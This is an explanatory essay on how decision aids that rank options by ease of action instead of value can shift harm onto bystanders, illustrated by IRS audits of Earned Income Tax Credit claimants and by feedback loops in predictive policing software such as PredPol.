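# Decision aids that optimize for ease of action and shift harm onto bystanders

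## How a decision aid can favor easy actions and harm bystanders

A decision aid is a system that scores, ranks or recommends options while a person or an institution formally makes the decision. Courts use decision aids to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, hospitals use them to spot patients at risk of sepsis, and cities use them to choose who gets scarce housing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult a risk assessment tool before trial.

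Some decision aids rank options by how easily staff can find a case or act on it, even though the institution adopted them for another purpose. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who are neither the tool's users nor its proper targets. For example, a city that wants fewer dangerous buildings might send its inspectors to the buildings they can enter and write up fastest. Tenants there would lose days of work waiting for visits that make nobody safer. The pattern has no settled name, though economists, statisticians and computer scientists have each named parts of it. The best measurements of it come from tax audits.

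The word "formally" in the definition needs some care, because the person who signs a decision may add very little to it. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. The court treated the score as a decision because a poor one "in almost all cases" led the bank to refuse the loan, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Such scoring is lawful only under certain conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the US government, similarly asks in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* whether a system's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. OPM says it generally is not if an official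 independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. A bad ranking does harm only to the extent that people follow it, and Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers for job seekers mostly ignored the tool's recommendations.

### The purpose and its stand-in

Every decision aid has a real objective and a proxy objective. The real objective is the result the institution says the tool is for, such as less crime or better health. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity the tool uses to rank options. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls the gap between them "target misalignment" and explains that it arises because nobody can observe what the institution cares about. A court may want to predict criminal activity, for instance, but no record exists of all the crimes people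 commit.

Liu and colleagues think such gaps mostly have causes other than careless engineering. Their example is the software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It predicts a patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how sick the patient is. Costs are what hospitals have on file, because they collect most of their data to bill insurers.

Medical cost is a doubtful proxy for health, but it doesn't measure ease. The relevant proxies here rise when staff achieve many successes quickly, cheaply and with little risk of failure. A tool that ranks by ease can predict very well and still cause harm, and the harm may grow with its accuracy. This differs from the poor prediction of a widely used sepsis model mentioned by Liu and colleagues, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

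### A ranking model

Suppose a tool has to rank a set of possible actions, and call any one of them a. Let p(a) be the chance that the action produces a hit, meaning that staff find what the tool was looking for. Let c(a) be the effort the action takes. A tool that favors ease ranks by

p(a) / c(a)

which is the chance of a hit per unit of effort. The institution should instead rank by

p(a)v(a) − c(a) − h(a)

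where v(a) is the value of a hit, h(a) is the harm the action does to bystanders, and everything is in the same unit, usually money.

The tool's formula omits two of these terms. Without v(a), it counts every hit the same, so it favors easy actions over valuable ones. It also leaves out h(a), so harm to third parties doesn't lower an action's score. An institution can make either mistake without the other. For example, an agency that ranks cases by the money it expects to recover is accounting for value, but its ranking may still ignore the harm it does to third parties.

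The term v(a) should measure the difference the action makes, which is easy to confuse with how serious the case looks. Liu and colleagues express the distinction in causal inference notation. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the institution acts, Y(0) the outcome if it does not, and X what it knows about the person. Many tools select people whose expected Y(0) given X is high, the ones at greatest risk if left alone. The selection that does the most good is based on the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) given X. These two selections can differ a good deal, because acting on a correct flag is worth little if the person was about to fix the problem anyway, however confident the prediction was.

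Dividing by effort is correct when staff time is short. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) points out that choosing cases under a fixed budget is an instance of the fractional knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. The best method is to take the goods with the most value per pound first, then the next best, until the bag is full. Similarly, an agency with a fixed number of staff hours does best by working down a list ordered by net benefit per hour. The error in p(a)/c(a) is in the numerator, which should be the net benefit, p(a)v(a) − h(a), instead of the chance of success alone.

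### A worked example

A hypothetical agency recovers money owed to it and has 100 staff hours to use on three kinds of check. Its payroll is the same however it uses those hours, so staff cost doesn't affect the comparison between checks.

| | Easy checks | Middling checks | Hard checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per check | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of a hit | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Money recovered per hit | $500 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
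| Harm to bystanders per check | $300 | $500 | $300 |
| Checks in 100 hours | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Expected hits | 95 | 90 | 4 |
| Expected money recovered | $47,500 | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| Total harm to bystanders | $30,000 | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Money recovered minus harm | $17,500 | $40,000 | $77,000 |

An agency that maximizes hits will spend all its hours on easy checks, which produce 95 hits, compared with 90 for middling checks and 4 for hard ones. If it maximizes money recovered, it will run middling checks and bring in $90,000. It will choose hard checks only when it subtracts the harm to bystanders, which leaves a net of $77,000 for hard checks, $40,000 for middling ones and $17,500 for easy ones.

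Fixing only one fault does not help much here, and can make things worse. When the agency switches from counting hits to counting money, it moves from easy checks to middling ones, and harm to bystanders rises from $30,000 to $50,000. If it instead starts counting harm but still values every hit equally, it keeps ranking easy checks first, provided a hit is worth enough to justify checking at all. This is because easy checks do the least harm per hit, about $316, compared with $556 for middling checks and $750 for hard ones. The agency chooses the hard checks only when it counts both money and harm.

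A single easy check does no more harm than a single hard one, but the agency can run ten easy checks in the time one hard check takes. An hour of easy checking therefore costs bystanders $300, compared with $30 for an hour of hard checking.

Favoring easy actions does the most harm when those actions also expose bystanders the most. The middling checks are as quick as the easy ones and always worse for bystanders. The same circumstances can make a case both easy to act on and risky for bystanders. For example, a person with a fixed address, no lawyer and one source of income is easy to pursue, and may well have a family living on that income. Whether ease and exposure overlap is an empirical question. If nobody else were exposed in the easy cases, ranking by ease would waste the agency's time without hurting many bystanders.

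### Two kinds of bystander

A bystander is someone whom the action harms but who is neither the tool's user nor the action's proper target. The tool or the official mistakes some bystanders for targets, as when police search a driver who is carrying nothing illegal. Others are harmed by an action aimed at someone near them, as when an agency freezes a debtor's account and the debtor's children go without necessities.

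Better prediction helps people whom a tool would otherwise wrongly identify, but it does little for people who are nearby. In 100 hours, the easy checks identify the wrong person five times, the middling checks ten times and the hard checks six times. Most of the $30,000 of harm from the easy checks presumably falls on people around the 95 whom the agency identified correctly, and a perfectly accurate tool would go on harming them. If all of it fell on the five people whom the agency checked for no reason, each would bear $6,000 of harm.

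Economists would call the harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' washing. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum apply the idea to computing in *Rethinking Optimization* (2025). They distinguish internal stakeholders, who often set the goals and limits of an optimization, from external stakeholders, who are affected by it but left out of its objective. In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues give the example of a home-rental platform whose operator could be perfectly fair to every guest and still disrupt the surrounding neighborhood by changing rents and who can afford to stay. Because the residents are not users, a definition of fairness to users leaves them out.

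Kulynych and colleagues also put the omission into mathematics. They imagine a well-meaning provider that tries to serve both its own interest and the public's, using its own estimate of what benefits the public. The externality is the gap between the public benefit it achieves and the benefit it would have achieved with a correct estimate. For a class of smooth objectives, they show that this gap grows roughly with the square of the error, so that small omissions cost very little. (Theorems on incomplete objectives, such as those in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), take up the general problem.)

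Errors in estimating harm matter more when an agency ranks its options under a tight budget, because they can change which option comes first. Suppose the invented agency counts harm to bystanders but underestimates it. If it counts a quarter of the true figure, it still chooses the hard checks and loses no net benefit. If it counts only a fifth, the middling checks appear slightly better, at $80,000 compared with $79,400. The agency switches to them, and the true net benefit falls from $77,000 to $40,000, which is no better than if it had ignored the harm entirely.

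Evaluations can also easily miss harm to nearby bystanders. The standard methods for estimating what a decision does to people assume "no interference", meaning that a decision about one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. Liu and colleagues list this among the assumptions that decision systems often violate, and harm to a bystander violates it. If the data has one row per target, it will have no row for the debtor's children.

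### What hit rates leave out

The hit rate is the share of actions that find what they were meant to find. If police search 100 cars and find contraband in 28, the hit rate is 28%. This measure can help detect discrimination. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applies a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If searches of one group succeed less often than searches of another, officers are probably searching the first group on weaker evidence. In the states with suitable records, searches of Hispanic drivers found contraband 22% of the time, compared with 28% for both white and Black drivers.

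The hit rate is much weaker as a measure of success, and it can mislead even without an algorithm. In August 2026, the Met Police's *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons* reported that officers in London had found weapons, drugs or other evidence of offending in 36% of July's searches, the highest rate in the force's history. The force presents the tactic as a way to get weapons off the streets and prevent violence. Yet in one year searches produced at least 3,800 weapons and more than 27,800 drug finds, and the hit rate gives a knife and a small bag of cannabis the same weight. In the model's terms, it measures p(a) and leaves out v(a).

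StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police stops, raised much the same objection in *A critique of new 'highs' in Met stop-search figures* (2026), arguing that the police had not said what July's finds were. It added that between January and May about 66% of searches ended in no further action, and that under 15% of searches were for offensive weapons. None of this proves that the searches failed to reduce violence, and the find rate can't show whether they did. The Met reports that the most serious violent offences fell by almost 20% over 18 months, though it calls stop and search just one part of its effort. The force has at least begun to record something closer to h(a), with supervisors reviewing, in about 14% of stops, how officers treated the person.

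### Selective labels

An agency often can't tell from its own records that it is pursuing the wrong cases, because it knows the outcomes only for cases someone chose to check. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have skipped trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how the same problem was recognized decades earlier in medicine, where it is called verification bias, because doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect have the disease. Similarly, in the child protection hotline data used in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome of a call is visible only if a worker screens the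 case in.

D'Amour writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. If the invented agency has only ever run the quick checks, its files show success rates of 95% and 90% but contain nothing on hard cases, so it has to guess how often hard checks succeed. If it guesses 20% when the truth is 40%, it will expect $37,000 net from hard checks and stay with the middling checks at $40,000. It will then never run a hard check, so it will never collect the data that could correct its guess.

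The gap in the records is wider for harm to bystanders. An agency at least learns whether each check it ran was a hit, but it may record nothing about how the check affected anyone else.

### When ease is a good reason

Public agencies nearly always have limited resources, so ease is a legitimate consideration for them. The institution's own formula includes effort, as c(a), and an agency that ignored it would help or catch fewer people than it could. Certainty also has merit because, other things equal, a higher chance of a hit means fewer people are checked for nothing.

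A cautious manager has another reason to prefer easy work. The hard checks in the example yield four hits on average, but with only ten attempts, there is about a one-in-six chance of two hits or fewer, which is less than the middling checks normally deliver. An agency that must defend its budget every year could reasonably give up some expected benefit to avoid that risk.

Small hits may also be worth more than the money they bring in. Frequent checks might persuade other people to pay what they owe, a possibility that Black and colleagues raise for taxes and leave to later research. If every hit deterred the same fixed amount of future losses, the middling checks would be worth more than the hard ones once that amount passed about $430 per hit, and the easy checks would be worth the most above $4,500. An agency with evidence for a figure that high would be right to spend its time on easy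 checks, even after counting the harm to bystanders. The mistake is to choose checks because they are easy, without asking what a hit is worth or who else is harmed.

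## Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes and runs one of the country's largest welfare programs, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The credit supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so a family whose credit exceeds its tax bill receives the difference as a payment. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest credit for 2014 as $6,143 for a family with three or more children and $496 for a worker with none.

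Families often get the rules about children wrong. A child must have one of several listed relationships to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year. Tie-breaker rules apply when two people could claim the same child. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS estimated that 42% to 49% of returns with the credit between 2006 and 2008 claimed it incorrectly. The agency therefore has good reason to audit some claimants.

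### How the IRS chooses returns

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two stages of audit selection in *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024). In the first, managers decide how many audits of each type to run, using planning software that uses past audits to predict results. They can set the software to bring in more money, avoid audits that change nothing, finish cases faster or get more replies. Officials told GAO that in recent years they had set it to bring in more money.

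An automated system called the Dependent Database picks most of the individual returns that the IRS audits. It compares each return with records of custody and child support orders, and with Social Security records that link newborns to their parents. A set of rules flags suspicious returns, a statistical model scores them for risk, and the IRS audits the highest-scoring returns first. In fiscal year 2022, the system picked the returns for about 265,000 of the roughly 327,000 audits by the division responsible for refundable credits. No examiner reviews the system's choices before the audits begin.

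The main measure of the system's performance is the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave a return unchanged. It equals 100% minus the hit rate, so it doesn't reflect how much each correction is worth either.

### What an audit by mail costs

The IRS conducted about 94% of its audits of EITC claimants for 2014 by mail. It sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove a particular claim, such as that a child lived with them. The examiner has few issues to check, and the taxpayer has to gather the evidence. If no adequate reply arrives by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the credit. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that examiners' time costs an average of $23.09 per EITC audit of a claimant without a substantial business.

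The taxpayer spends far more. Responding to a mail audit takes 30 hours on average and costs $643 in expenses and lost time, according to earlier research that Elzayn and colleagues cite. These figures cover all kinds of mail audits and leave out stress and the wait for a refund.

The wait can be the worst part of an audit for a family that filled in its return correctly. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants start before the IRS has paid the refund, and the agency then freezes the credit until the audit ends. Black and colleagues quote the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, on households that need their refunds for rent, car repairs or healthcare. If the audit letter goes to an old address or the family can't find the right papers, it may lose money it was entitled to, and the children, whom nobody suspected of anything, go without too.

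The IRS counts an unanswered audit as a success. It records the case as a "change", which lowers the no-change rate and makes the selection look more accurate. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, the agency closed 25% to 36% of audits selected using the Dependent Database because the taxpayer never responded. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to reply. GAO warned that because managers use past results to plan new audits, they could pursue people who don't answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. IRS officials accept that some people who don't respond are eligible, but say past research didn't suggest there were many.

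### Random audits

Because of selective labels, the IRS can't tell from ordinary audits how much tax people underreport. It therefore also audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program, checking each one almost line by line. The program covered 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014. The IRS samples different groups of taxpayers at different known rates (stratified sampling), and researchers weight the results to represent the whole population.

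These audits show a mismatch between where the IRS directs its audits and where the most tax goes unpaid. Black and colleagues report that the share of people who understate their tax by at least $200 rises with income, and the average understatement is largest in the top tenth. Yet in 2014 the lowest earners faced a higher audit rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. The true mismatch is probably larger, since even random audits miss some evasion by the rich.

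Black and colleagues used the same data to compare models that predict the likelihood of underreporting with models that predict the amount. They used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million returns. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was trained to predict whether a return understated tax by at least $200. Only 3.5% of the audits it selected found nothing substantial, but all its audits together detected just $3.05 billion. With a random forest trained to predict the amount, 23.3% of audits found nothing substantial, but the total detected was $10.22 billion.

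An older, simpler method, similar to the one the IRS has historically used, also detected more money than the first random forest. It detected $6.07 billion and found nothing in 12.8% of its audits. An agency choosing among these three models by hit rate would pick the one that detects the least money.

The likelihood model selected no one in the top fifth of incomes for audit. Misreporting by high earners is harder to predict, so ranking taxpayers by the certainty of misreporting leaves them out even when they owe the most. Black and colleagues also tried adding standard fairness constraints to the model, but this worked much less well than changing what it predicted. Requiring it to find the same share of noncompliant people in every income group cut the tax detected to $0.69 billion and still left the richest under-audited.

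### The racial gap

Elzayn and colleagues studied which taxpayers face these audits. Their team, which included researchers at the IRS and the Treasury, had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and the nearly 72,000 random audits.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from three things: first name, surname and the small census area where the person lives. Call this probability b, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. One way to estimate the gap in audit rates is to weight each taxpayer by these probabilities:

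ΣbY / Σb − Σ(1 − b)Y / Σ(1 − b)

The other is to fit a straight line to Y as a function of b and take its slope.

The two estimates are biased in opposite directions. The weighted average is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same b. The slope is too high if, among people of the same race, audit rates rise with b. Using voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race, the researchers found that both conditions hold. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

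The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The second gives 1.71% and 0.36%. The IRS thus audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it did not use race to select whom to audit.

Almost all of the gap comes from audits by mail. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more, but this accounts for only 20% to 21% of the gap. Another 70% to 73% arises because the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants, even among those who underreported similar amounts.

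### Choosing again under another objective

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used counterfactual selection, which reruns the choice of cases under a different objective on data with known outcomes. They treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population of claimants, ranked them by some measure of error, and selected the top 1.45%, matching the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Then they estimated the audit rate for each racial group using the first of the two methods, which gives the lower estimate.

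They repeated this for two objectives, total underreporting (which includes hidden income and false deductions as well as credits) and overclaimed refundable credits alone. They tested each objective once with the true amounts, which the IRS could never know in advance, and once with predictions from a random forest that had largely the same information as the IRS.

| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audited return | Audited returns with any underreporting |
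|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a | n/a |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 100% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 90.2% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 100% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 89.1% |

Ranking returns by predicted credit overclaims nearly reproduces what the IRS actually did. Ranking them by total underreporting reverses the racial gap, so Black claimants face fewer audits than others. One predictive model finds $10,164 per return and the other $5,952, but their hit rates are almost the same, around 90%. An agency that tracked only its no-change rate would therefore have little reason to prefer either.

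The gap reverses because the two objectives target different kinds of error. Credits for a child are capped, but the amount of income a person can hide is not. The largest total errors therefore belong mostly to people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they seem poor enough for the EITC. Of the returns with the largest true total underreporting, 86% understated business income and 27% wrongly claimed a dependent. Of those with the largest credit overclaims, 27% understated business income and 80% wrongly claimed a dependent.

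The rates of these errors also differ by race. About 27% of Black claimants' returns wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues say this is likely because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. But Black claimants were much less likely to be in the top 1% of cases by business income hidden (about 0.05%, compared with 0.21% of other claimants).

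The IRS's objective of finding overclaimed credits explains only part of the gap in audit rates. If the IRS could detect every overclaim perfectly, Black claimants' audit rate would be 1.08 percentage points higher than others', but the actual difference is 1.96 points. Poor data may account for part of the rest. Birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father, which makes valid claims harder to confirm. Better records would help these families, but the IRS would still look for the same errors.

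### Whether the harder audits pay

An audit of an Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, 16 times as much as other EITC audits. If the agency ranked returns by total underreporting, these claimants would go from 3% to 93% of its EITC audits. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. On their figures, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but audits chosen by the predictive model would detect about $4,200 more per return.

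That conclusion assumes that the IRS keeps doing the same number of audits. If its audit budget stayed fixed, it could afford only about a tenth as many. The cheap audits detect about $178 for each dollar of examiners' time, and the expensive ones about $29. These are averages, and an agency that did fewer expensive audits could pick the best of them. Subtracting $643 per audit for the taxpayer's trouble hardly changes the comparison. The average harm from a cheap audit would have to reach about $5,000 before the expensive audits did more good per dollar.

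Black and colleagues found the same tension across all incomes. They simulated an IRS with an audit budget of $125 million, roughly the yearly cost of the actual audits, and ranked returns by the amount each audit would recover per dollar spent. Audits of the top tenth of earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so almost all the returns selected this way came from low earners. These simulated audits detected about $21 billion, compared with $2.2 billion when they ranked returns by predicted amount alone. A manager with a small budget and a revenue target would therefore have a strong case for auditing low earners.

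However, these calculations probably make cheap audits look better than they are. The amounts recovered come from line-by-line random audits, while the costs come from ordinary ones, so in the simulation a brief exchange of letters finds everything a thorough audit would. Elzayn and colleagues also give costs based on the random audits, which are $263.51 for EITC returns without substantial business income and $1,110.90 for those with it. With these costs, the harm needed to make the hard audits the better choice falls to about $3,300. That is still a lot of harm from one letter, though an eligible family that loses its whole credit could lose more.

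Mail audits are also cheap partly because of IRS policy. Black and colleagues note that the agency chose to check low earners by letter and to treat silence as an admission. If examiners had to establish that a taxpayer who didn't reply was ineligible, each case would take longer and low-income returns would look less attractive to audit.

### How well the case fits

This case involves a proxy objective, a cheap action and harm to families who did nothing wrong. It is less clear whether the IRS pursued credit overclaims because they are cheap to pursue. Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap in audit rates to a policy of prioritizing them, but don't show what motivated the policy.

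The IRS may have had other motives for auditing EITC returns. In 1997 the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. Federal law also requires agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS has included audits of EITC returns in its plan for reducing them. But Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors.

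Still, the IRS seems to audit more EITC claimants because those audits are cheap. Officials told GAO that EITC audit rates can exceed those for some richer taxpayers because EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them. Black and colleagues also found that the actual pattern of audits in 2014 resembled the one their simulated agency chose when it ranked by return per dollar. The resemblance suggests that cost influenced the IRS's choices, but an agency that wanted to reduce improper credits would produce a similar pattern.

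Many of the people audited had made errors, so they were not bystanders. When Elzayn and colleagues selected returns by predicted credit overclaims, about 11% of them had no underreporting. If the IRS's own selection was about as accurate, roughly 44,000 of its 408,000 audits of EITC claimants for 2014 fell on households that owed nothing more. The real number could be quite different, since the IRS's records don't separate ineligible families from eligible ones who failed to reply. Children and other relatives who depended on a frozen refund would add to the number of bystanders, even where the claimant had made a mistake.

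The racial gap shows that the burden of audits falls unevenly and that much of this unevenness comes from the choice of objective, but it doesn't measure the number of bystanders either. A Black claimant who wrongly claimed a nephew is a proper target for an audit, though that audit may be a poor use of an examiner's time compared with auditing a contractor who hides most of his income.

### Changes since 2023

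In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's early findings supported the existence of a racial gap. He said the agency was considering whether to select returns for broader tax problems instead of EITC overclaims. That September the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores treated information about where children live, which it expected would both improve returns and narrow the gap.

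The number of EITC audits then fell sharply. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), reports that the division handling most of them started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 the year after. But the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total barely changed, and nearly all the audits it had planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000. Moving staff within the division reduced audits of EITC claimants but did not assign more examiners to audit the rich.

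The IRS also began testing two new ways to select returns. One uses a machine learning model intended to find credit errors more accurately. The other looks for inflated business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits and checks them by mail, which could make business audits much cheaper. TIGTA had no results from either pilot in May 2025, and it criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had also agreed to GAO's recommendation to exclude audits closed for lack of an adequate reply when calculating the no-change rate.

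Staff cuts soon overtook these reforms. More than 25,000 IRS employees lost their jobs or retired early in 2025, including about 3,600 tax examiners, according to WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion that fiscal year, down from $10 billion, and that the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes that the Treasury points to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue early in fiscal year 2026. But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, so the rise is weak evidence about audits.

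The cuts seem to have especially affected difficult audits. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,264 in 2026. According to Taxgirl (2026), the additional tax that examiners proposed after field (in-person) audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the figure for mail audits rose in 2025.

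Something similar happened after earlier budget cuts. Black and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15% of its examiners who audit by mail but 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. The recent totals don't separate EITC claimants from other taxpayers, so it isn't known whether these claimants now face a larger share of the remaining audits.

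## Predictive policing

The IRS can check its choices against random audits, but police have no comparable record of all the crime in a city. They learn of an offense only when a resident reports it or an officer comes across it. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments send patrols there. Some versions instead forecast who will commit crimes. The real objective is to reduce crime, but the software uses a proxy objective of predicting how many incidents will be recorded.

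How good this proxy is depends on the type of crime. People usually report stolen cars to the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Drug possession enters the records mainly when an officer finds it, so those records partly show where officers were looking. A tool that learns from officers' discoveries and also decides where officers go creates a feedback loop, in which its past recommendations produce the data that shape its next ones. Selective labels keep the loop going, because a district without patrols yields no discoveries that could correct the forecast.

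### How PredPol chooses where to patrol

PredPol was one of the first such programs and reportedly among the most widely used. According to The Markup (2021), professors at UCLA developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that a burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain the method. They divide a city into squares 150 meters wide, about the size of a block, and estimate the crime rate in square n at time t as

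λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's usual crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary boost for each past crime in the square, with tᵢ the time of the crime. On average, each crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω is how fast the boost fades. For each shift, the software maps the 20 squares with the highest rates, and officers patrol them when they aren't answering calls.

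The formula contains nothing about residents' race or income, but it can't distinguish a square with a lot of crime from one where police record a lot of crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what happens when police records are skewed. To estimate drug crime in Oakland, California, without police data, they built a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used drugs.

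Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely nonwhite, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

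They also simulated a feedback loop by assuming that officers would record 20% more crime in the squares the algorithm sent them to, and adding these extra crimes to its data. The gap between the forecasts for those squares and those for the rest of the city then kept widening.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. She added that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. She is right, but the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%. Nobody could check that size against real patrols, because Oakland's police weren't using PredPol.

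### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that color.
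3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same color.

The model assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime at the true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police. It also assumes, for now, that nobody else reports crimes.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. A few early finds in A bring more patrols to A, which lead to more finds there. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so an imbalance that arose by chance in the first few weeks becomes permanent. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters equal to the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

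A long record makes the result less random but no more accurate. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, district A will keep getting close to 62% of patrols, even though the districts have equal crime. An officer who picked a district at random each day would eventually discover that the crime rates were the same.

Now suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

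0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

On average, the share of new balls that are black is always higher than B's current share, unless one color is missing. When B has half the balls, 52.4% of new ones are black on average, and when B has 52.4%, the figure is 54.8%. B's share therefore keeps rising, and in the long run the officer goes to B every day, although B should get only 52.4% of patrols if patrols should match crime.

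The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. If the urn starts with one ball of each color and follows its average course, B reaches 90% of patrols only after more than 30 billion finds. A bigger difference between the districts speeds this up. So does dropping old incidents, because the early record then stops slowing changes in the split.

An agency that watched its hit rate wouldn't notice the problem, because the rate goes up slightly. Patrols find a crime on 11% of days when they all go to B, compared with about 10.5% under the correct split. Meanwhile, A gets no patrols, and residents of B bear the whole burden of being policed.

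Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match crime rates, which is debatable. The split that prevents the most crime depends on how much difference one more patrol makes in each district, and that can't be determined from crime rates alone. But a department that wants to concentrate its patrols should at least base that decision on evidence about prevention, which the urn model doesn't provide.

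### Oakland in the urn

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug crime had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the next had 379 and 2.82. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols shared between them, in proportion to its estimated drug use. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days each, the model converged on sending 100% of patrols to the first area.

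They then compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 past incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day. The busiest area should have received 61.0% of patrols, but the model again assigned it all of them.

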